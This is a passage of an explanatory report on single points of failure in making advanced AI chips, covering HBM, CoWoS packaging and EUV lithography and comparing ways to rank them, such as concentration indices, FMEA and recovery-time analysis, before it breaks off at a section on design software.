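# Single points of failure in the making of advanced AI chips, and the missing data that make them hard to rank

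## What counts as a single point of failure, and how an AI chip is made

An AI accelerator is a chip package built to train or run AI models. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are the best-known examples. Each package combines one or more processor chips, which do the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feed them data. Making an accelerator involves software firms, chip designers, factories, memory makers, packaging plants and the companies that supply tools and materials. At several steps, only one, two or three companies in the world can do the work.

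A single point of failure in the AI chip supply chain is a supplier, site or process step whose loss stops the output in question because nothing can replace it in time. Governments, companies and researchers try to find and rank these points, usually starting from market shares. Market shares show how few suppliers there are, but not how much stock is in warehouses or how long a replacement would take, and a ranking depends on both.

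### Failure, bottleneck and chokepoint

The idea of a single point of failure has a long history in reliability engineering, but other fields define it differently. The US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), a standard for finding weak parts in military equipment, defines a single failure point as an item whose failure brings down the system and is not compensated for by redundancy or an alternative procedure. NENA's *Single Point of Failure*, a glossary entry for emergency-call systems, includes any component whose failure takes down more than half of the total system. Open Risk Manual's *Single Point of Failure* includes any unique source or pathway that typically has no alternative.

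These differences matter for chips. *Breaking the Memory Wall* (2025), by the market research firm TrendForce, projected that the Korean company SK Hynix would ship 59% of all HBM in 2025. Losing SK Hynix would therefore pass the 50% test. Under the 1980 standard, it depends on whether Samsung and Micron, which make the rest, could fill the gap. They probably couldn't soon, since all three companies were effectively sold out in 2026, but some HBM would still reach the market. Whether that reduced supply counts as a failure depends on how much output the planner needs.

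For accelerators shipping this year, a clearer candidate for a single point of failure is the step that joins processor and memory in one dense package. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's advanced processors, also does this packaging, using a method it calls CoWoS. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, see no current alternative at comparable scale or yield.

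A bottleneck is the step whose capacity currently limits total output. That step may have several suppliers, and it can change over time. According to *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, packaging was the limit from late 2024 to early 2025. TSMC then added packaging capacity, and memory became the limit. By 2026, SemiAnalysis's *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* counted TSMC's 3-nanometre processor wafers among the biggest constraints. The main suppliers at each step stayed the same throughout.

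A production step that is only a mild bottleneck can still be a single point of failure. Epoch AI estimates that four designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced processor wafers. Phones, PCs and networking chips took most of the remaining wafers, so a designer that needed more could outbid a phone maker. That kept processor fabrication from being the main limit. But outbidding wouldn't help if TSMC's factories stopped, because TSMC runs roughly 90% of the capacity for making these wafers.

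A chokepoint is a concentrated node (a node is any one supplier, site or process step on a map of the chain) that a firm or state can use to deny supply to others. For example, new US export controls closed the Chinese market for HBM even though no factory had failed. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, by Epoch AI's account, before the market closed. Published lists often mix up the terms. Epoch AI calls scarce CoWoS capacity a chokepoint, while Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, writes of the political power that comes from controlling "bottlenecks". Anyone comparing two lists has to check whether each one ranks scarcity or the power to deny supply.

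Purchasing distinguishes a sole source, the only supplier that exists, from a single source, the only one a buyer has chosen to use. The Dutch company ASML is the sole source of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns with 13.5-nanometre light, though *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) mentions an argument that other techniques could produce high-end chips at a significant loss of efficiency. A designer that uses only SK Hynix's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in an accelerator has a single source, because Samsung and Micron also sell HBM. A 2015 RAND study of US Air Force suppliers lists single sourcing among practices that bring efficiency but can also make supply chains more brittle.

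In chips, the difference between the two can nearly disappear for a time. Before using a new supplier, material or tool in production, a chipmaker runs a series of tests called qualification. In 2023, when Nvidia was planning to add HBM suppliers, I-Connect007's *Manufacturers Anticipate Completion of NVIDIA's HBM3e Verification by 1Q24* put qualification at two quarters. Processor designs are harder to move to another manufacturer. I-Connect007's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* reports that designers fix most chip designs one to three years in advance. Samsung and Intel also trail TSMC at 3 nanometres, and the result is what the article calls a "temporary single-supplier dynamic". The usual measure of concentration, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), is the sum of squared percentage market shares. It ranges from near 0 for many small suppliers to 10,000 for one, and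 does not account for the time a buyer needs to switch.

### Three choices that come before any ranking

The 1980 standard requires the contractor to write down ground rules, as far as possible before the analysis begins. These include a measurable definition of failure for each specified output, with allowable limits. For chips, the planner would similarly need to settle whose supply to protect, which output must continue, and how long an interruption is tolerable.

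Whether something is a single point of failure depends on whose supply is at stake, because one event can be a disaster for one buyer and a small gain for another. In April 2025 the US government banned sales of Nvidia's H20 accelerator to China. TrendForce (2025) relayed press reports that Nvidia cancelled its H20 orders and released the production slots it had reserved at TSMC, which then assigned the lines to other work. Chinese buyers lost their source of new H20s, but world output of advanced chips need not have fallen, and other customers had more capacity to bid for. A planner for a Chinese cloud company would therefore put the export licence near the top of a list of single points of failure, while a planner protecting total world production might leave it off.

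Choosing which output to measure mostly means choosing between this year's accelerators and next year's growth. If ASML delivered no new EUV machines for a year, chipmakers could maintain current output with the machines they have, provided that spare parts and service continued, but expansion would stall. Losing CoWoS packaging would stop production of finished accelerators within weeks. Losing design software today would mainly affect chips due in later years, if designers fix most designs one to three years ahead. Planners concerned with this year should therefore rank these failures differently from planners concerned with 2028, even when they use the same facts.

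An interruption causes trouble when the time to recover exceeds the time to survive. Time to recover is how long a lost node takes to return to full output or be replaced, and time to survive is how long the rest of the chain can keep producing without it. Nvidia's H20 chip provides rough figures for both. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Adds 300K H20 Orders on China Demand Surge* (2025) recounts that when the US government agreed in July 2025 to let H20 sales resume, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said restarting the supply chain would take nine months. The existing stockpile was reportedly 600,000 to 700,000 chips. The same article carried one report that Nvidia had told Chinese clients supplies were running low, and a view from supply-chain sources that stocks would cover short-term demand, so time to survive was in dispute even for a single product from a closely watched company.

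### From design files to a finished module

An accelerator begins as a circuit description. Engineers at a designer such as Nvidia use electronic design automation (EDA) software to write the description, simulate the chip and check the design before manufacture. They license some ready-made circuit blocks from other firms. When the design is finished, they send the manufacturer a set of files containing the pattern of every layer of the chip, a step called tape-out.

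A mask maker, often a department of the manufacturer, turns each layer's pattern into a mask, a plate that works like a stencil for light. The manufacturer is usually a foundry, a company that makes chips that other firms design. Its machines coat a silicon wafer with light-sensitive material, project the mask's pattern onto it, etch the exposed shapes and add new material, then repeat these steps for the next layer. This work is called leading-edge fabrication when it uses one of the newest commercial processes. A finished wafer carries many copies of the processor, each called a die. Testers probe the dies on the wafer to screen out defective ones.

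Meanwhile, in a separate process, the memory maker fabricates wafers of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, and then makes the dies stackable. Hsu (2025) describes the steps in order in a conference presentation. The maker etches vertical holes through the silicon, fills them with copper, adds wiring, and forms tiny solder bumps on the front. It then bonds the wafer to a temporary carrier, grinds the back until the silicon is very thin, adds bumps there too, removes the carrier, stacks the dies and moulds a protective material around them. Each die ends up 30 to 50 micrometres thick, according to TrendForce, and common stacks hold four, eight or twelve dies.

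Taller stacks are more likely to fail, because one bad connection can ruin all the good dies in the stack. If each added layer succeeded 99% of the time (a figure chosen only for illustration), about 89% of twelve-layer stacks and 85% of sixteen-layer stacks would work. Manufacturers also use different stacking methods, so one maker's spare capacity can't easily replace another's. SK Hynix melts the bumps and fills the gaps in one process, while Samsung and Micron press the layers together with a film between them.

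Each stack sits on a base die, which manages the traffic between memory and processor. The newest generation, HBM4, doubles the number of data connections from 1,024 to 2,048. Memory makers lack the equipment to build such a base economically for occasional use, so some now turn to foundries. TrendForce describes TSMC working with SK Hynix on HBM4 and with Micron on the later HBM4E. This creates a common dependency, an input shared by suppliers that look independent, so one failure affects them all. A chip designer who adds Micron as a second source to guard against trouble at SK Hynix may still depend on TSMC for both.

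Packaging joins the processor to its memory. In CoWoS, the processor dies and HBM stacks sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring, which is attached to a larger base called the substrate. *US Microelectronics Packaging Ecosystem* (Noor, Kottur and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the foundries that package their own wafers from specialist contractors for outsourced assembly and test (OSATs). After final testing, an electronics manufacturer mounts the finished package on a board with its power supply and other parts to make the module that server makers buy.

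| Step | Kind of supplier | Published timing |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Chip designer, EDA vendor, licensor of circuit blocks | Most designs fixed one to three years ahead, as I-Connect007 reports |
| Masks | Foundry's mask shop or specialist mask maker | No separate figure in Epoch AI's model |
| Processor fabrication | Foundry | About 16 weeks before shipment |
| Memory fabrication and stacking | Memory maker, sometimes with a foundry for the base die | Complete before packaging, so at least 8 weeks before shipment |
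| Packaging | Foundry or OSAT | About 8 weeks before shipment |
| Final test and module assembly | Foundry, OSAT or electronics manufacturer | No separate figure; after packaging |

The figures in weeks come from Epoch AI, which treats them as uncertain ranges. They measure how long before shipment a chip draws on each kind of capacity, not the full duration of each step. They also go out of date quickly. *From Latency to Reaction* (2025), from the semiconductor trade association SEMI, finds that fab cycle time, the average time a wafer takes to go through its whole process, has grown 14.8% a year since 2020, a rate that doubles it in five years.

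Huang's nine months for the H20 looks very long compared with these lags, given that the design was finished and no factory had been damaged. Much of the difference is probably waiting time, since TSMC had given the lines to other customers. Recovery from a real loss would involve that queue as well as the repairs, so a planner who adds up only processing times will underestimate how long it takes.

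Processors and memory come together at packaging, so if packaging stops, both pile up in front of it. SEMI found that this happened on a small scale in 2025, when limited CoWoS capacity left semi-finished wafers accumulating. If memory production stops, packaging can continue only until the stock of HBM runs out, however many processors are waiting. Time to survive therefore depends on where in the production process stock is held, and companies rarely publish that.

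### Who ranks these nodes, and why

Cloud companies want a steady supply of accelerators. In the second half of 2025, the large ones expanded their inventories of ordinary server memory and planned purchases for 2026 and 2027, according to I-Connect007. Major customers have gone further with HBM, reportedly offering to pay for new SK Hynix production lines, including the EUV machines. An offer that large is fairly good evidence of how much buyers fear a shortage.

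Industry ministries also want continuity, preferably at home. The US government has subsidised domestic chip factories, and Noor and colleagues looked for the weak links that would remain. They put the US share of advanced packaging at 3%. A new factory in Arizona reduces US dependence on foreign fabrication, but if it has to send its wafers abroad for packaging, the US still depends on other countries for that step.

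Defence planners want assured supply in a crisis. The US Department of Defense has warned that reliance on a single source, or a few, can put missions at risk, and it treats more competition as a priority. GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, describes a 2018 review of the defence industry that covered numerous single-source and sole-supply risks. But planners have trouble identifying suppliers deep in the supply chain, which they divide into tiers: tier 1 sells to the buyer directly, tier 2 sells to tier 1, and so on. In February 2023 the department ordered the collection of data from its prime contractors and their first two tiers of suppliers, which GAO says produced data on 110 critical weapon systems. Many of the materials and tools used to make a chip come from suppliers below those two tiers.

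Officials who run export controls look for leverage at the same nodes. An irreplaceable supplier gives them that leverage if it falls under their government's jurisdiction or an ally's, and they used it in the HBM controls on China.

AI-governance researchers have a different use in mind, and Sastry and colleagues give the argument at length. Building a frontier AI model takes data, algorithms and computing power. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and therefore hard to control. Computing power comes from physical chips, which governments can detect, count and keep out of someone's hands. They can detect them because a large training run needs thousands of chips in one or a few places. A concentrated supply chain makes all three easier, because nearly every advanced chip passes through a few companies. A country that wanted to escape oversight also couldn't quickly build a parallel chain,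 since EUV machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Sastry and colleagues conclude that governments could use computing power to see who is building advanced AI, steer resources and enforce rules. They don't endorse particular policies, and they list evasion, decoupling and excessive concentration of power among the dangers.

Later proposals turn this into a way to monitor production. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would rather track chips through a narrow supply chain than search for secret data centres, partly because developers may learn to spread one training run over many sites. Epoch AI data cited by Koopmanschap and Barten offer some support. Researchers had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but had identified the facilities for only 15% of them. This comparison somewhat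 overstates the advantage of chip tracking, because the search for facilities covered only large ones.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes draft treaty text. Monitoring under the treaty would start at the fabrication of HBM and processors and follow each chip through testing, packaging and assembly to a declared data centre. Plants that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, six include production tracking and three include inspections of chip factories.

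The argument's supporters themselves question how long it will hold. Scher and colleagues point to China's emerging domestic supply chain and expect the bottlenecks to loosen the longer an agreement takes. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier AI chips is infeasible today but would become feasible if dangerous systems came to need much less computing power, because a smaller and simpler factory would then be enough. They assess only technical feasibility, not law, commerce or sovereignty, and a scheme that depends on access to factories in Taiwan, South Korea and elsewhere could easily fail on those grounds.

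Monitoring also calls for slightly different criteria than continuity planning. An inspector wants few sites, so three memory makers are nearly as easy to watch as one. The sole maker of a cleaning chemical could be a serious worry for a cloud company, but an inspector would learn little from its sales about how many accelerators leave a factory.

Still, all five groups can work from much the same list, which includes TSMC, ASML and the HBM makers, but they disagree about whether the concentration should last. Cloud companies, ministries and defence planners would like more suppliers, as would the competition authorities that Sastry and colleagues mention. Export-control officials lose leverage if a new supplier is beyond their reach, and a monitoring scheme needs one more company to agree to let inspectors in.

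## Choosing how to rank single points of failure

Planners who agree on a list of critical suppliers still need a way to rank them. Engineers, competition lawyers, purchasing managers and network scientists have each developed methods for this, but the methods need different data and can put the same suppliers in opposite orders.

### Removing one node at a time

Power-grid operators plan by the N−1 rule, which requires the grid to keep supplying its customers after losing any one of its N components. To check this, they simulate the loss of each line or generator separately, recalculate the flows and see whether anything overloads. A planner can do the same with a map of the chip supply chain by deleting one node at a time and checking whether the others can still produce the required output. If they can't, the deleted node is a single point of failure.

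Some failures require the loss of more than one node. Reliability engineers call a group of nodes a cut set if losing all of them stops the system. A cut set is minimal if restoring any one of its nodes gets the system working again. A single point of failure is therefore a minimal cut set with one node.

Whether HBM has a single point of failure depends on how much supply must continue, and cut sets show the exact level at which the answer changes. Suppose three makers supply 57%, 22% and 21% of the market, and none has spare capacity.

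| HBM supply that must continue | Minimal cut sets |
|---|---|
| Any at all | All three makers together |
| 40% of normal | The largest maker plus either of the others |
| 50% of normal | The largest maker alone |
| 80% of normal | Any one of the three |

If a planner needs only 40% of normal supply, none of the memory makers is a single point of failure, but if the planner needs 80%, three of them are.

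Removal tests need fairly little data, only who supplies whom and who could replace whom. But they can't remove a supplier that is missing from the map, so gaps in the map can make the supply chain look more resilient than it is. If two HBM makers buy their base dies from TSMC and the map leaves that out, the test treats them as independent. Testing combinations also takes a lot of work, since a map with 200 nodes contains 19,900 pairs and about 1.3 million groups of three.

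The bigger difficulty is that, for chips, the result of a removal test can depend on how long the outage lasts. A yes-or-no answer suits power grids because they store little electricity and reroute power almost instantly. Chips can sit in a warehouse for months, and qualifying a new supplier can take two quarters or more, so the same node can pass the test for a one-month outage and fail it for a six-month one.

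### Scoring severity, likelihood and warning

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) adds likelihood and warning time, which a removal test ignores. A team lists the ways each part of a system can fail and scores each failure from 1 to 10 on three scales: severity, likelihood of occurrence, and difficulty of detection before it does harm. In the common version, the team multiplies the scores:

risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

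The result runs from 1 to 1,000, and the team deals with the highest numbers first. Much of the method's appeal is that it relies on people who know the system and needs no statistics.

Multiplying the three scores is hard to defend, though. Suppose a team gives the loss of the main packaging supplier 10 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 5 for detection. It gives repeated late deliveries from a substrate maker 5, 5 and 4. Both totals come to 100 when multiplied, although the packaging failure would stop most accelerator production and the late deliveries would only slow it.

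The scores are ranks, so a severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 5 but not necessarily twice as bad. The team could relabel the top of its severity scale as 12 without changing the scale's order, and packaging would then score 120 and come first. If it relabelled the 5 as a 6 instead, the late deliveries would score 120 and come first. Neither change adds any information about the suppliers. A low detection score can also rank a catastrophe below a minor problem. A devastating failure that is unlikely and easy to detect in advance scores 10 × 2 × 1 = 20, while a nuisance that scores 3 on each scale gets 3 × 3 × 3 = 27.

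The 1980 Defense Department standard contains a sounder version, which multiplies measured quantities:

criticality = β × α × λ × t

Here λ is the part's failure rate, t is the operating time, α is the fraction of the part's failures that are of the type being ranked, and β is the probability that such a failure ends the mission. The product is the expected number of mission-ending failures, so a value twice as large means twice as many expected failures. But λ is estimated from large numbers of similar parts, and there are too few packaging plants, with histories too short, to estimate how often one shuts down for a quarter.

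In 2019 the American and German car industries' joint FMEA handbook replaced the risk priority number with a lookup table that gives severity the most weight. A chip planner could similarly keep the scores for severity, occurrence and detection separate and sort by severity first.

### What the HHI measures and what it hides

The HHI is the sum of squared percentage market shares. It needs no other data, which probably explains why it is used so often. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same index. In the economics paper *Artificial Intelligence*, Akimitsu (2026) applied the index to the whole chain behind AI, from minerals to models. The paper's results for four steps in making a chip are given below, with the equivalent number of suppliers calculated from each.

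| Step | Leading share | HHI | Equivalent equal-sized suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | 74% (top three) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| HBM | About 57% (top firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging (CoWoS) | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| EUV lithography | 100% (ASML) | About 10,000 | 1.0 |

US competition agencies treat a market as highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800, so all four qualify. AI models and cloud computing, which get most of regulators' attention, score lower, at about 1,150 and 1,410. Akimitsu concludes that concentration is worst where antitrust law can do the least about it, because a merger review can't create a second maker of EUV machines.

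The shares mostly come from market-research firms, and Akimitsu attaches a confidence grade to each figure. Where a source lumps small suppliers together, the paper leaves their combined share out of the index, which makes the index a lower bound. This hardly matters for packaging, where the remaining 10% could add at most 100 points. A more serious gap is that leading-edge fabrication has no company-level index, only the figure that 92% of it is in Taiwan, so a ranking by these indices alone would leave out TSMC's processor factories. Silicon wafers, fabrication equipment and AI accelerators also have no index, only a leading share.

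Economists have long warned that a concentration index depends on where the analyst draws the market's boundary. Akimitsu replies that each of these markets is a single production step with few or no ready substitutes, so a high index reflects a real bottleneck. This is a good answer to the boundary problem, because spare memory capacity can't be used to print circuit patterns. But it doesn't explain what happens within a market when one supplier fails.

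Squaring and adding market shares loses the number a planner needs most, the size of the particular supplier that might fail. Shares of 57%, 22% and 21% reproduce Akimitsu's HBM index of 4,174 exactly, and shares of 50%, 40% and 10% give almost the same index, 4,200. Yet losing the second-largest supplier would remove 22% of supply in the first market and 40% in the second.

Because the index ignores switching time, it makes design software look safer than it is. Design software ranks lowest of the four, with the equivalent of almost five equal suppliers. But a chip company that has built its working methods around one vendor's tools can't move a half-finished design to another vendor's in a few weeks, so it effectively has one supplier during that project.

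Concentration scores also leave out substitutes from outside the market. Akimitsu gives cobalt refining, part of the chain that powers data centres, a score of 6,241, well above HBM. But the same paper reports that cobalt-free batteries had more than 55% of the electric-vehicle market in 2025, and that recovered scrap equals a quarter of US cobalt consumption. Accelerator makers have no comparable alternatives in an HBM shortage, so it would be odd to rank cobalt first among threats to AI chips.

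The index also depends on whether each node is a company or a country. Two of the three HBM makers, SK Hynix and Samsung, are Korean, so counting by home country instead of by company raises the HBM index from about 4,200 to over 6,500. Akimitsu finds an even wider gap for AI models. The 2025 index is about 490 by developer, but Chinese and American organisations released 48% and 41% of that year's frontier models, and those two shares alone give an index of about 4,000 by country. The right unit depends on the threat, since a factory fire hits one company while an export ban can cut off every company in a country.

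With all these faults, the HHI is still a cheap way to decide where to look first, though it makes a poor final ranking.

### Time to recover against time to survive

David Simchi-Levi, an operations researcher at MIT, worked with the carmaker Ford on a method that directly accounts for stocks and switching times, described in *From Superstorms to Factory Fires* (Simchi-Levi, Schmidt and Wei, 2014). Ford estimated how long each supplier site would need to return to full output after a disruption. A computer model then removed the site for that long and calculated Ford's best response, such as drawing down stock or shifting production elsewhere. The site's score was the loss that remained.

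A second calculation finds the time to survive. It needs data on stocks, demand and alternative suppliers, but not the supplier's own recovery estimate, which may well be optimistic. The method also doesn't require guessing how likely a fire or an earthquake is, because it measures the damage from an outage whatever the cause.

Ford's direct suppliers ran about 4,400 sites. In the model, about 61% of these sites could each be lost without affecting Ford's profits, and only about 2% would have had a large effect if lost. Most of a long list of suppliers may therefore not matter.

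A simplified version fits in one line:

lost output = share lost × (time to recover − time to survive)

If the time to survive is the longer of the two, the loss is zero. The example below uses Akimitsu's indices for packaging, memory and design software. The other numbers are invented to show how the calculation works.

| Node lost | HHI of its market | Share of output lost | Time to recover | Time to survive | Lost output, in months of normal production |
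|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sole maker of a cleaning chemical | 10,000 | 100% | 4 months | 5 months | 0 |
| Main packaging supplier | 8,100 | 90% | 9 months | 1 month | 7.2 |
| Second-largest HBM maker | 4,174 | 22% | 12 months | 2 months | 2.2 |
| One design-software vendor | 2,030 | 30% | 18 months | 12 months | 1.8 |

The chemical maker has the highest possible HHI but ranks last, because buyers hold enough of the chemical to outlast the interruption. The software vendor is in the least concentrated market, but losing it would reduce output by nearly as much as losing the memory maker, though in a later year. If the second-largest HBM maker had 40% of the market instead of 22%, the output lost without it would rise from 2.2 months to 4.0, while the HHI would barely change.

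Small errors can reorder this table. If the chemical maker needed eight months to recover instead of four, the loss would rise from zero to 3.0 months and the chemical would move from last place to second. Since companies rarely publish either time, planners will often have to work with ranges.

The formula assumes that output stays down until the day it fully recovers. If output returned steadily over the whole period, the total loss would be half as large. "Share lost" should also count only the share that rivals can't make up, so spare capacity equal to 5% of the market would reduce the memory maker's 22% to 17%. Losses at different steps can't simply be added together, because losing both packaging and memory for the same month removes one month of accelerator output, not two.

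The main obstacle to using this method is getting the data. Ford could ask its own suppliers about their stocks and recovery plans, and it knew its own production schedule. A government or an outside researcher has no such relationship with TSMC's chemical suppliers. Even so, this method fits the definition of a single point of failure better than the others here, because it measures time. A planner with poor data would probably do better to roughly estimate the quantities this method needs than to rank by the HHI just because the HHI's inputs are easier to find.

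### Why a cheap input can stop production

One of the Ford findings is that many of the sites whose loss would have hurt the company badly made inexpensive parts, and Ford spent little with them each year. Purchasing departments may overlook such sites because they tend to give most attention to the suppliers they pay most.

Akimitsu explains why spending is a bad guide, starting from the share of a product's cost that goes to one input:

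θ = (p × x) / C

Here p is the input's price, x is the quantity used in each unit of the product, and C is the product's total unit cost. A 1% rise in the input's price raises the product's unit cost by θ%. Suppose a chemical accounts for 0.1% of the cost of an accelerator. If its price rose tenfold and the manufacturer used the same amount, the accelerator would cost only 0.9% more. But if the chemical became unobtainable and nothing could replace it, the manufacturer would make no accelerators. The danger with such an input is losing the supply, and its price is almost no guide to how serious that would be.

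Akimitsu's main example is gallium, a metal that refiners recover as a by-product of aluminium production. China makes about 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, roughly 900 tonnes a year. It required export licences for gallium in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024, and the price outside China rose sharply. Akimitsu reasons that this had a negligible effect on the cost of a finished chip, because a chip's value lies in its design and fabrication. However, the White House's *2021–2024 Quadrennial Supply Chain Review* (2024) cites a US Geological Survey estimate that completely ending China's net exports of gallium could reduce US GDP by about $3.1 billion.

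Gallium illustrates the principle better than it illustrates the danger to AI accelerators. According to the same review, the semiconductor industry uses gallium mainly in non-silicon wafers for power, radio and LED chips, whereas AI processors use silicon wafers. The argument applies more directly to the specialised chemicals and gases that processor factories use every day.

The ranking also needs a qualification for partial shortages. If half the supply of a cheap chemical disappeared, accelerator makers could pay ten or even a hundred times the old price with little effect on their total costs, so they would outbid makers of cheaper goods. The low cost share that makes a total loss so dangerous gives them some protection in a partial one, provided that suppliers can sell to the highest bidder. An export ban removes that protection for buyers in the country it targets.

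Cheap inputs are also easier to stockpile, unless they spoil in storage. A manufacturer can afford to hold six months' supply of an input that accounts for 0.1% of its costs far more easily than six months' supply of high-bandwidth memory. If a cheap sole-source chemical keeps well, the planner should check how much of it buyers already hold before ranking it near the top.

### Following a failure through a network of firms

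A planner using any of these methods has to decide which nodes to examine, and may never hear of a small company four tiers down the supply chain. Network measures instead start from records of who sells to whom and calculate the importance of every firm in them. Simple versions count a firm's customers or the number of shortest paths between other firms that run through it. More elaborate ones simulate a failure and trace its effects through the network.

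Diem, Borsos and colleagues (2022) did this for Hungary in *Quantifying Firm-Level Economic Systemic Risk from Nation-Wide Supply Networks*. Hungarian firms report their sales to other firms for value-added tax, and the researchers used those records to map a network of about 90,000 companies. They then let each company fail in turn. Customers that lost an essential input cut production in proportion, and their own customers and suppliers cut back in response, until the network settled. A firm's score is the share of national output lost by the end:

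score of firm i = sum over all firms j of (j's share of total output × fraction of j's output lost when i fails)

About thirty firms, or 0.035% of the companies, each affected around 23% of national production when they failed, while 99.8% of companies each affected less than 1%. A firm's position in the network, rather than its size, explained which failures affected production most. Economists usually use tables of trade between whole industries, but the researchers concluded that these can't reveal this sort of risk because they combine high-risk firms with harmless ones in the same industry.

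Evidence from natural disasters supports the emphasis on particular links. In a study that Akimitsu cites, the economists Jean-Noël Barrot and Julien Sauvagnat found that disasters that hit suppliers caused large losses for their customers, mainly where the input was specific and hard to replace.

The Hungarian model still relied on assumptions about replacement. A tax record shows how much one firm paid another, but not whether the buyer could have bought the same thing elsewhere. The researchers used industry-level judgements about which inputs are essential, and treated a supplier with a small share of its industry as easier to replace. The network measure therefore has the same problem with market share as the HHI. The only maker of one chemical would look replaceable if its industry code covered hundreds of other chemical companies. The model also had no data on inventories, so it may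 exaggerate the effect of short interruptions.

The more basic problem for AI chips is that no public dataset covers the supply network. Hungary's tax authority can see sales between Hungarian firms, but the chip supply chain runs through the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the United States, and no single tax authority can see all of it.

### Two official screening systems

Governments have to compare thousands of products, so their systems rely on statistics they already collect. In September 2024 the US Department of Commerce launched a tool called SCALE, which rates supply-chain risk in 431 American goods industries. *Remarks by Assistant Secretary Grant T. Harris at Supply Chain Summit* (Harris, 2024) describes more than 40 indicators in three groups, which cover an industry's importance to the government, its exposure to disruption, and the difficulty of recovery. The last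 group includes substitutability and projected recovery times. Commerce's experts set the thresholds and weights, and the tool produces a map of industries colored from red to green.

On paper, this is broader than any of the methods above. The White House review that published the first findings from SCALE also includes a wider list of measures for federal agencies. The list contains both the HHI and "runway", the time a country can last on existing stocks, which is close to time to survive. Runway falls under the heading of agility, but the discussion of agility in the semiconductor chapter covers ports, air freight and substitutability, and has no estimate of how many weeks' supply of any chip input the country holds.

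Among four semiconductor categories (bare wafers, integrated circuits, fabrication equipment and testing equipment), Commerce rated bare wafers the highest risk because they feature in China's industrial strategy and China has a large and growing share of world exports. China's share of US wafer imports rose from about 6% in 2019 to 13% in 2023, although the United States doesn't rely heavily on any one source. Commerce rated fabrication equipment a lower risk than wafers or chips because its sources are generally diversified and the geopolitical risk is relatively low.

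For anyone planning the supply of AI chips, that order looks reversed. Fabrication equipment includes EUV machines, and the same review calls their single manufacturer a "glaring exception" to the diversity of the equipment market. The rating covers the whole category, so it can obscure the risk from one irreplaceable machine when most other machines have several makers. For example, if nine kinds of equipment each scored 2 out of 10 for risk and one scored 10, the average would be 2.8.

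The ratings concern the exposure of the US economy, with particular attention to imports from adversaries. By that standard, it's reasonable to worry more about wafers from China than about EUV machines from the Netherlands, an ally. But a planner protecting the growth of world accelerator production would rank EUV machines far above 13% of one country's wafer imports.

Some of SCALE's broader findings distinguish between industries less than they seem to. Nearly every industry scored high on at least one indicator, but with 40 indicators that is almost bound to happen. If each indicator had an independent 5% chance of a high score, 87% of industries would have at least one. A more useful finding is that over 60% of industries import from a narrower set of countries than the world market offers. Many of those dependencies are therefore choices, the national equivalent of a single source,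 and buyers could diversify without waiting for new factories.

Outsiders can't check SCALE's ratings, because Commerce has decided not to publish the tool's internal mechanics or its ratings dashboard. Harris told the summit that SCALE would have flagged protective medical equipment as a systemic risk if it had existed five years earlier. That may be true, but the claim was made with hindsight, after the pandemic. Crowell & Moring's *Department of Commerce Unveils New Tool to Inform Supply Chain Risk Mitigation* (2024), a law firm's note to clients, says the government lacks the most accurate data, because companies would have to disclose confidential information to provide it. The note also lists six vulnerable inputs that SCALE identified for AI data centres: backup generators, printed circuit boards, new cooling technologies, cement, networking equipment and semiconductors. Because the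 list treats semiconductors as one item, it is too coarse to separate HBM from packaging.

The European Commission's screening is simpler and much easier to reproduce. In *Strategic Dependencies and Capacities* (2021), it examined about 5,200 product categories in trade statistics and counted a product as a dependency if it met three conditions. The HHI of its non-EU supplier countries had to exceed 0.4 (4,000 on the 10,000-point scale). Non-EU countries had to supply more than half of EU countries' total imports of it. Imports from non-EU countries also had to exceed the EU's own exports, a rough sign that European producers couldn't replace them. The Commission found 137 such products in the most sensitive parts of the economy, and judged 34 of them especially hard to diversify or replace.

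Fixed cut-offs make the results easy to check but exclude some products arbitrarily. A product that comes from three countries with shares of 50%, 30% and 20% has an index of 3,800, so it drops off the list, even though losing the largest source would remove half of the imports. The export test can also mislead. Strong exports show that European factories make something in the category, but not that they could switch to the particular grade a chipmaker needs, or how soon.

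A national or regional point of view matters even more here than for SCALE. ASML is Dutch, so the EU doesn't depend on imports for EUV machines, and the Commission's test gives it no reason to flag the most concentrated step in the chain. A later paper by Commission economists, *An Enhanced Methodology to Monitor the EU's Strategic Dependencies and Vulnerabilities* (Arjona, Connell and Herghelegiu, 2023), added a search for single points of failure in the world trade network. A worldwide search could in principle pick out a Dutch monopoly, but international trade codes group EUV machines with other chipmaking equipment.

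## Assessing chip design software, licensed designs and chip designers

Official screening systems rely largely on customs statistics, which cover little of chip design, the first step in making a chip. Design software and circuit designs cross borders as downloads and licences, so a planner has to assess them by reading company accounts and consulting analysts who know the tools.

### From circuit description to tape-out

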